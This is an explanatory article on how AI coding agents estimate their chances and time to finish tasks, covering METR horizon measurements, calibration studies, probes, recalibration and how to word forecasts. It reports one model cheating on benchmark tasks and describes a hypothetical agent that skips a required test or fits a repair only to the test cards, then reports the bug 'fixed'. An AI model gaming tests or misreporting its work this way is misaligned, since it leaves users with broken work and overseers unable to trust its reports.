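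An agent that knew which third a task belonged to could forecast much better than the curve. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it could forecast 50% for those tasks, 100% for the tasks it always completes and 0% for the tasks it always fails. Its Brier score would be 0.083, compared with 0.25 for forecasting the base rate of 50% on every task, and its AUROC would be 0.94. The three models in the SWE-bench Pro study had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64 when they forecast before starting work. Those were different tasks, but the gap suggests that agents could forecast much better without getting any better at the work.

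The two-minute limit applies only to someone who knows nothing about a job except its length. An agent with good evidence that it always fixes a certain kind of three-hour bug could be justified in saying "I'll fix it". A few successful runs are not quite enough evidence for that, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will still succeed six runs in a row more than half the time.

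Later models show a similar spread. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR's collection had 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. A long task consists of many steps, and failing at any one of them can ruin the whole. If every additional minute of human work brings the same risk, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

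p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under Ord's model, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would have a 25% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task, an 80% chance at about 2.6 hours and a 99% chance at about 7 minutes. The model is attractive because it uses only one number and gives a reason why high reliability requires such short tasks.

METR's results count against a constant failure rate, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon for any agent. For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic fit gave about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, about a tenth as long. Part of this gap comes from errors in the human completion times, which tend to lower the 80% figure. METR also made a rough correction for those errors and fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as tasks get longer. The horizons became 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes, whereas a constant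 rate would put the 80% horizon at 2 hours 12 minutes. An extra minute therefore seems to add less risk to a long task than to a short one.

A single constant rate fits GPT-5's results even less well. If each run of a task at the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

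Ord's idea could still hold if each task had its own failure rate, but then a task's length alone would not be enough to predict the chance of success. Differences between tasks could also explain why the risk per minute appears to fall. The long tasks that agents complete may be the ones that suit them, in which case an agent does not become less likely to fail as it works. These explanations are hard to distinguish using METR's data because the curve compares tasks of different lengths, not different moments within one run.

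### How precise the horizons are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, because a few tasks can have a big effect. When it left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. One possible reason is that several of the public tasks involve optimising a program, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which counts against leaked answers as the explanation.

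Better results can also shorten the horizon that the curve gives. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the surprising failures on short tasks, a steeper curve fitted the data, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. An engineer interested in 80% reliability should be especially wary of a curve whose upper end moves this easily.

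Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons would be 28% to 47% higher if METR took account of people's failed attempts, which suggest that the tasks are longer than the successful times imply. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether a particular agent can do a particular five-hour job.

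### The latest measurements

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long.

A model released in June raised a different problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so its horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. Metavert gives the three results:

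- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The engineer counts a faked repair as a failure, so the lowest figure is closest to what she needs. The highest shows how badly she could overrate an agent if she checked only whether its work passed the tests.

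By November, METR was describing some new models without giving them a time horizon. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but based this mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

On November 20, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the longer horizons are based on the less reliable kind of measurement.

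### Other kinds of work

An agent's horizon for software is a poor guide to its horizon for other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, partly because models perceive images poorly. An agent with an 8-hour horizon for code might therefore have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes for these visual tasks. If the engineer's bug appears only when somebody clicks through the checkout page, the relevant horizon could be closer to the shorter one.

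Task length does not always predict a model's success. In SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect how long a job takes, and METR does not know why the usual drop in success on longer tasks did not appear.

METR's original tasks are also tidier than most real jobs. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of earlier conversations and come with an automatic test of success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the quality of the whole result instead of running tests. The November update included some tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers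 considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

Companies' own records show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. Faisal puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment by Naam, and Google's at about 9 minutes.

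These ratios are imprecise. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models, so he inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, which would shorten the internal horizons. But these errors would have to be enormous to close a gap of more than thirtyfold. The research group Epoch AI also found that strong benchmark results did not carry over to its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

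The success rate of OpenAI's agents also depends heavily on the kind of job. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A forecast of 46% for every job would be far too low for the checks and far too high for the coding. If the engineer starts keeping records of her own agent's work, she should note the kind of job as well as how long it would have taken a person.

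## Correcting the agent's estimate

The engineer could use her records to correct her agent's 70% estimate, or she could ignore the estimate and forecast from the records alone. The estimate is worth keeping only if it adds information that the records lack. People often know things about themselves that an observer would miss, such as how tired they are. If models have similar knowledge of themselves, an agent could be the best judge of its own chances.

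### Does an agent know itself best?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the standard test of this idea. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. Models did this poorly until the researchers trained them on examples of their own behaviour. A model could simply have learned its habits from those examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first. If the first model still predicted itself better, it probably had "privileged access", meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot get.

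Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to answer more like a Claude model. Its predictions about itself tended to follow its new behaviour, although they had not trained it to predict that behaviour.

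These tasks are very different from fixing a bug. Binder and colleagues suggested that a model might work out its short answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about. That would explain why models failed with longer answers, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. An agent can hardly work out a whole repair this way, because the repair depends on dozens of edits and on tests not yet run. Models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

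Other researchers doubt that even successful self-predictions show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training differ in many ways that could make one of them better at predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related finding that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model gave no advantage beyond this similarity.

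Most of the evidence suggests that privileged access doesn't help a model predict its own success, and if that's right, the engineer can leave that dispute aside. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of them would answer correctly. When the models saw only the question, they predicted each other's success about as well as their own. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

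*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' test on two small models, using the models' claims about how they would behave if a conversation were different. Again, a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model itself did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found instead that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to respond. But this ability did not carry over easily from one model or task to another, so the finding is weak support for trusting an agent's forecast about an unfamiliar bug.

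Records seem to help more. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways on a range of tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior when they saw an abstract description of the test, and 0.19 when they also saw their own measured history. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outsider, reached 0.28. So the engineer has no particular reason to ask the agent itself for a forecast, and could instead give its record to whichever model forecasts best.

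### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, might contain information about its chances of success that its stated forecast leaves out. Researchers can train a probe, usually a simple formula, to predict an outcome from these numbers. The engineer would need access to the model's internals to use a probe, and companies that sell closed models don't usually give customers that access.

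Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes on models' activations to predict whether the models would solve maths and coding problems before they had written anything. The probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings, and usually did better than predictions based on a problem's length or wording. On one set of competition maths problems, the probes predicted how hard students found a problem (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

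Even this information may not be private to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, and at first found no consistent difference. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could predict one model's success by predicting another's. On questions where two models had different results, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for maths. A model may have some private information about whether it remembers a fact, but fixing a bug is probably more like solving a maths problem, where the study found no such advantage.

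Probes can also estimate success while an agent is working. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded two models attempting more than 1,200 repair tasks, up to ten times each. Their probes detected whether the current code was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of later edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on two small models in a crafting game predicted eventual failure after a single round, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86.

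Such a probe, like an agent's stated confidence, can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks, so a high AUROC doesn't show that an engineer could use it to pick out failing runs and stop them early. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two bugs that an agent attempted ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first bug a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts, without using any information about the individual attempts. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUROC is 0.5.

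With many tasks, comparisons between attempts at the same task hardly affect the overall figure:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task, which was less than 0.07% in the data from Silva and colleagues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on those data to predict how each attempt would end from activations in the first ten turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.51 for both models, so they could rule out a strong early signal but not a weak one.

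The signal was stronger late in a run and for weaker agents. Even so, replays of recorded runs suggest that stopping attempts early would solve more tasks on a fixed budget only if the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Silva and colleagues' probes may still be useful for judging the current code, which is a different problem from predicting how a run will end.

### Fitting a curve to the log

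Recalibration needs neither introspection nor access to the model. It replaces the agent's stated probabilities with ones that match its record, in three steps.

1. The engineer keeps a log. For each task she records the stated probability before she knows the outcome, and later whether the task succeeded by a test she chose in advance.
2. She fits a curve that turns stated probabilities into success rates.
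3. When the agent gives a new forecast, she finds it on the curve and uses the corrected figure instead.

Platt scaling is a common way to fit the curve. One version works with odds:

corrected odds = A × (stated odds)^B

A computer finds the values of A and B that make the logged outcomes most probable. Changing A moves all the forecasts up or down, and B controls how much the differences between the agent's forecasts for different tasks count. Setting B to 1 keeps those differences in full, while setting it to 0 removes them, so every task gets the same corrected odds, which match the agent's overall success rate.

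Recalibration can correct the average forecast, but as long as B is positive it keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. In the SWE-bench Pro study, for example, reviews by GPT-5.2 Codex put the average chance of success at 73% when the true rate was 35%, and their AUROC was 0.58. The table shows roughly what an ideal curve would do with forecasts like these, and with forecasts that rank tasks better. It assumes that the logarithms of the stated odds follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

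| AUROC of the stated forecasts | Corrected forecast for a typical failure | Corrected forecast for a typical success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.58 | 34% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 74% |

At an AUROC of 0.58, the agent's corrected forecast is effectively about 35% for every task. If the engineer delegates 20 bugs, she should expect seven repairs instead of the 14 or 15 that the raw forecasts imply, and she can reserve her colleague's time for the other 13. But if she can delegate only seven bugs, the forecast doesn't help her choose which ones.

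A very low calibration error can be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues report that GPT's reviews had an expected calibration error of 0.01 after Platt scaling. But predicting 35%, the overall success rate, for every task would have produced an error of zero. Correcting the average is still a big improvement, since the raw reviews had a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for a constant 35%.

Recalibration is more useful when the forecasts already rank tasks well. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on other models' exam results and then used it to judge answers to trivia questions. Fitting a curve to 5% of the trivia data cut the model's calibration error from 0.105 to 0.031 and left its AUROC, a measure of ranking, unchanged at 0.896.

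The engineer might get more useful estimates by asking for them when the agent finishes the task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated their confidence after every step. Their early estimates predicted success poorly, but their final ones had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.93 on web research and 0.79 on command-line tasks. These are much higher than the AUROCs for the separate agents that reviewed finished patches in the SWE-bench Pro study, though part of the difference may come from how much the tasks varied in difficulty. She should fit a separate curve for each stage, since an estimate of 70% before the work can correspond to a different success rate than 70% after it.

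### How long a log, and when to restart it

The number of tasks a user needs to log depends on what she wants to correct. If an agent succeeds on 35% of 30 logged tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Thirty tasks are therefore enough to show that an average forecast of 73% is far too high. With 100 tasks the margin is about 9 points, and with 400 it is about 5.

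Learning whether the agent can rank tasks takes more data. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the AUROC of GPT's reviews ran from 0.46 to 0.70, so the reviews might have been no better than guessing. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the interval's width, to between 0.52 and 0.64. The 5% of data that Xiao and colleagues used was about 700 answers. An engineer with only a few dozen tasks should probably ignore the curve and use the plain success rate, because she cannot estimate B reliably.

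The log should also include tasks with low forecasts. If she delegates only bugs that the agent rates at 70% or higher, she will never find out whether it fixes about 40% of the bugs it rates at 40%. Delegating a few low-rated bugs, ideally ones that don't matter much, would provide that data.

A new model version makes the old curve unreliable because models err by different amounts. In the SWE-bench Pro study, for example, Gemini's reviews were much more overconfident than Claude's. If an upgrade raised the success rate of the engineer's agent from 35% to 70%, the old curve would still estimate about 35%, and she would give her colleague many bugs that the agent could have fixed.

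When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on maths problems rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of simple probes used to predict its success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss. The study tested probes rather than the model's stated forecasts, but an engineer who changes the effort setting has similar reason to recheck her calibration curve.

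She should restart the curve but keep the old log, which still shows which kinds of bug are hard. Silva and colleagues recorded two models whose success rates correlated at 0.86 across 500 shared tasks. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that a predictor trained on eight models worked well on two new ones, but was badly calibrated on a new set of questions until they corrected it. A change in the kind of work can therefore make a forecast as unreliable as a change of model can.

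Restarting the count is a nuisance for small teams. A team that logs five bugs a week needs 20 weeks to reach 100, and may have changed models by then. The team can reach 100 sooner by having each new version of the agent redo old bugs that the team still has tests for. The agent must not be able to read the later fixes in the code's history, or its measured success rate will be much too high.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

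An engineer without a log can instead change the question that asks for the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues ran a standard review of finished patches and a second review they call adversarial, in which they told the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle, before giving a probability.

One patch was supposed to make the website OpenLibrary return an extra book identifier. The standard reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed. In another case, the adversarial reviewer dismissed its own concerns as minor and gave an 85% chance to a patch that also failed.

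| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, standard review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, adversarial review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Average drop in forecast, correct patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Average drop in forecast, wrong patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
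| AUROC, adversarial review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but any change that lowers forecasts will improve the calibration of an overconfident reviewer. A better test is whether forecasts fall further for wrong patches than for correct ones. GPT's forecasts fell by almost the same amount for both, so the instruction to look for bugs seems to have lowered them without helping the model tell wrong patches from correct ones. Platt scaling corrected the same overconfidence far better, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.30.

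Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for wrong patches than for correct ones, which suggests that they found some real faults. With 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23. That is cheap if it stops a broken checkout page from going live, but the engineer should test whether it improves her own agent's ranking before she pays for it on every job.

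An engineer can correct the average later by recalibrating, so she should choose how to ask for forecasts by how well the answers rank tasks. Kaddour and colleagues combined each model's forecast before the work with its standard review. For GPT, taking the lower of the two reduced calibration error to 0.32, while taking the higher raised it to 0.44 but gave GPT's best AUROC, 0.68. With a long enough log, an engineer might do better taking the higher forecast and correcting it with Platt scaling. However, the advantage could easily be chance, and the same method had an AUROC of only 0.51 for Gemini.

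### Training an agent to forecast

A developer can also train the model to give better forecasts in the first place. Hathidara did this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household chores. At every step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. Every step then earned a calibration reward based on the Brier score of c against the eventual outcome, Y:

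reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's average score is highest when it states its actual chance of success. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by saying 20%, and 0.35 by saying 90%. This is a proper scoring rule, but it reliably rewards honesty only if the agent cannot gain by changing the outcome. Hathidara also rewarded success. In each of 120 rounds of training, the agent attempted four chores six times each, and the training reinforced its behavior in attempts that earned more than the average for that chore.

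Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an added term that affected how the agent spread its forecasts. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many chores as before. Much of this gain came from learning the base rate. Successful attempts are short, so they made up only 5.7% of all steps. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which recalibration could have achieved without any training.

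But the agent also got better at ranking steps by their chance of leading to success, which recalibration cannot improve. Measured over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The calibration reward probably caused these gains, because a version trained only to state its confidence in the right format showed no clear improvement on either measure.

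The agent mostly learned which chores it would fail. Its AUROC for attempts at the same chore did not clearly improve, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. This makes sense at the first step, when every attempt at a chore looks the same.

In TextWorld, another text-based simulation, training did improve the agent's early forecasts about attempts at the same task, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. Hathidara could not tell whether the gain came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often. A model twice the size improved slightly on the chores, possibly by chance. Coding agents are much more capable than the agents in these simulations and work in far messier conditions. Their greater capability may make the remaining problem harder, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the stronger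 an agent was, the less its successful and failed attempts at the same task differed.

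## Wording the forecast

An accurate forecast can still mislead its reader. If an agent tells an engineer "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes," she has to guess what counts as fixed, how sure the agent is, and when she will hear if the repair goes wrong. The sentence also sounds like a promise. A better forecast would be longer because it would give these details, but it should include only what helps her plan.

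### What a usable forecast contains

The agent should name the test that will count as success. It may consider the bug fixed when its own tests pass, while the engineer needs her customer's card to go through. She should settle the test before work starts, because an agent that chooses it afterwards can pick one its repair already passes. Wording such as "The existing checkout tests pass, and so does a test payment with a foreign card" would leave little room for disagreement.

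Even a percentage is ambiguous without such a test. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about three in ten of the days that get this forecast. Many pedestrians thought it meant rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, and New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning. An engineer could similarly take "a 70% chance of fixing card payments" to mean that seven in ten cards will work.

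The probability should refer to the principal's deadline, because a later fix won't save the engineer's release.

An agent should forecast time and cost as ranges. "20 minutes" could mean its best case, its middle estimate or a limit it expects to meet. "8 to 50 minutes, with 80% confidence" is clearer, and the user can check later whether about 80% of such ranges contain the actual time. The time range for a working repair can be based on successful runs alone, but the cost range should include failed runs, because the user pays for those too.

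The agent should also say whose time it is estimating and when that time starts. "Two hours of work" might mean two hours for a human programmer. An estimate of the agent's own time should include waiting for tests to run or for the engineer to approve a command.

Conditions can hide a lot of risk. Suppose the agent gives itself an 80% chance of success provided that the test server stays up, the payment provider's logs are complete and nobody else changes the checkout code. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, and the repair fails whenever one of them doesn't, the overall chance of success is

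0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 58%

The agent could truthfully report either 80% or 58%, but the engineer needs the 58% to plan. The agent should therefore include ordinary risks in its probability and list only conditions the engineer can settle herself, such as whether she will send it a password.

The software that runs the model is an easily overlooked condition of a forecast. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Code continues until the model treats the task as solved, while Codex often stops at a certain time. GPT models take 2.5 times as many turns on average in Claude Code as in Codex. A time or cost forecast based on runs in one program may be badly wrong for the other, even with the same model.

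The engineer also needs to know whether a figure comes from a record or from an impression. If the agent has fixed 14 of 20 similar bugs, she can calculate a 95% confidence interval for its 70%, though it is wide, from about 48% to 85%. She can't do that if the agent arrived at 70% by reading the bug report. Agents often have no memory of earlier jobs, so one that claims "I usually fix these" without a log to consult is also guessing at its past success rate.

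Finally, the agent should say when it will revise the forecast. A fixed time suits a principal with a deadline, and the agent can revise it sooner if, for example, a repair fails. The probabilities agents give during a job have been a poor guide to which runs will fail, so the update should also report facts such as which tests still fail and how much the agent has spent.

Promises about conduct belong in a separate sentence from forecasts of results, since the agent can control its conduct far better than the result. "I'll run the card tests and have it fixed by half past two" mixes a step the agent can promise, running the tests, with a result it can only predict. One simple convention is to use "I estimate" for results and "I will" for conduct. If the page still rejects cards at half past two, the engineer can check the "I will" sentences to see whether the agent broke a promise.

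### "Fixed in 20 minutes", rewritten

Suppose the engineer has a log of 20 similar bugs. The agent fixed 14 of them, including 10 within half an hour and 7 within 20 minutes. At two o'clock, it could write:

> I estimate a 50% chance of fixing this by 2.30 and a 70% chance of fixing it at all. By "fixed" I mean that the existing checkout tests and your new foreign-card test all pass. If I succeed, I expect it to take 8 to 50 minutes from now, including test runs, and I expect the job to cost $4 to $15 whether or not I succeed (both are 80% ranges). I'm assuming you'll send me the password for the payment provider's test account. These figures come from your log of 20 similar bugs. I haven't read the code for this one yet. I will run all of those tests before I report a fix, and I will stop if the cost reaches $20. I've scheduled a message to you for 2.15 with a new estimate, and I'll write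 sooner if my first repair fails.

The one-line version is:

> 50% chance of passing your card tests by 2.30, 70% eventually, going by 20 similar bugs. I'll message you at 2.15 either way.

Based on the same log, "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes" had about a one-in-three chance of coming true. The agent could have written any of the three messages with the same evidence.

The short version leaves out the cost, the time range and the password. It is enough for a routine bug when the engineer is at her desk and can answer questions. The long version is worth reading before she gives a customer a completion time, because the customer can't see the agent's log and won't know what the estimate depends on. She can put the format in the agent's standing instructions so she doesn't have to ask for it each time, and have her software insert the figures from the log.

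### How people read confidence

The agent could save words by writing "I'll probably have this fixed by 2.30", but people disagree widely about what such words mean. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him gave figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

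Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers will understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the panel's terms on members of the public in 24 countries, who read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the official definitions when the numerical range appeared beside the word. An agent can also combine words and numbers to sound less mechanical, for example by writing "about 50%, so please have a backup".

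A phrase such as "I'm not sure" can change how people use an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine prefaced its answers with first-person doubt, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and more of their own answers were correct. This seemed to be because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

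This suggests that an agent should express doubt in the first person. "I may not be able to fix this" is probably more effective than "Payment bugs can be complex". But if the agent adds the warning to every job, it won't help the engineer tell which jobs are more likely to fail.

Readers' confidence can also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people had after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the answers' accuracy and were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence narrowed both gaps.

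The extra detail in the long version of the engineer's forecast could make her trust the 50% more than a log of 20 bugs warrants. This is one reason to put the probability first and cut anything she won't use.

Both studies used questions with short answers. Agents' forecasts about whole jobs have often been poor, and wording that accurately conveys an agent's confidence will also convey its errors. Readers may allow for some vagueness in "probably" but assume that "70%" was measured. An agent that gives a number should therefore say where it came from.

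### Why Scrum stopped saying "commitment"

The 2011 revision of the Scrum guide replaced "commitment" with "forecast", which is a precedent for keeping forecasts and commitments apart. The revision notes, reproduced by InfoQ (2011), say that development teams "do not commit to completing the work planned" and that their forecast will change as they learn more. *The New, New Sprint Backlog* (Starr and Cromwell, 2011) explains that the revised guide also uses "forecast" in its definition of the sprint backlog, the team's plan for the sprint.

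*Commitment vs. Forecast* describes how the old word, "commitment", caused problems on both sides. Managers and customers took it literally and made further plans that depended on every item being finished. Developers began to treat finishing the list as the goal, so they rushed, took shortcuts and handed over work that did not meet their own standard for "done". Product quality usually suffered. Teams then began to pad their estimates to escape the pressure, which made the estimates less useful for planning.

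An agent can take some of the same shortcuts. If the engineer holds it to "20 minutes", it can meet the deadline by skipping the foreign-card test or by writing a repair that works only for the cards in the test. It would then tell her "fixed" at 2.20, but a customer still couldn't pay.

Some people worried that the word "forecast" would let teams relax, since nobody can blame them for missing one. In response, Scrum kept commitments but moved them. Mountain Goat Software's *Top 5 changes in the 2020 version of the Scrum Guide* describes how the 2020 guide attached one to each of the three things a team maintains. The list of possible future work has a product goal, the plan for the sprint has a sprint goal, and the finished software has a "definition of done".

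The rewritten message also separates forecasts from commitments, but it doesn't commit the agent to a goal. Human developers can often reach a broad goal by dropping some items on the list. A coding agent with a single bug to fix has nothing to drop, so it has less reason to promise a goal. The evidence from Scrum is also fairly weak. The case against "commitment" comes from practitioners' experience, and a manager who wants a guarantee can treat a "forecast" as one.

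### Leaving the time out

The agent could also decline to forecast how long a task will take. For several months, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to do roughly that. In the *Claude Code System Prompt* of 9 December 2025, a rule headed "Planning without timelines" barred Claude from suggesting timelines in its plans, such as "this will take 2-3 weeks".

The rule then became broader. *Claude Code*, a third-party copy of the instructions for version 2.1.50 (released on 20 February 2026), forbids predicting how long tasks will take, both for Claude's own work and users' projects. The banned phrases include "should be done in about 5 minutes" and "this is a quick fix". Another copy, *Doing Tasks*, is undated and uses the softer "avoid" instead of "never".

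The rule has probably been removed since then. The company Piebald extracts the instructions from each release of Claude Code and lists their parts. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* for version 2.1.114, from 17 April 2026, includes several parts on how to do tasks but none on time estimates. The parts on doing tasks in the list for version 2.1.186, which Piebald dates to 22 June, don't include one either. The lists give only a title and a short description for each part, so a longer part could still contain a sentence about time.

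In July, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that newer models can use their judgement in many cases where older ones needed strict rules. The article gives examples about code comments and planning documents but does not mention time estimates, so it is unclear whether Anthropic dropped its rule on time estimates because the forecasts improved or only because it wanted fewer rules.

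None of the copies gives a reason for the ban, but good reasons are easy to find. Even the best recent models' time estimates are typically off by a factor of more than two. An agent that estimates three weeks for an afternoon's work may persuade its principal to drop a job worth doing, or may itself choose a smaller repair than the code needs. People will also plan around any time the agent gives. If it hadn't mentioned 20 minutes, the engineer might have kept her colleague at his desk.

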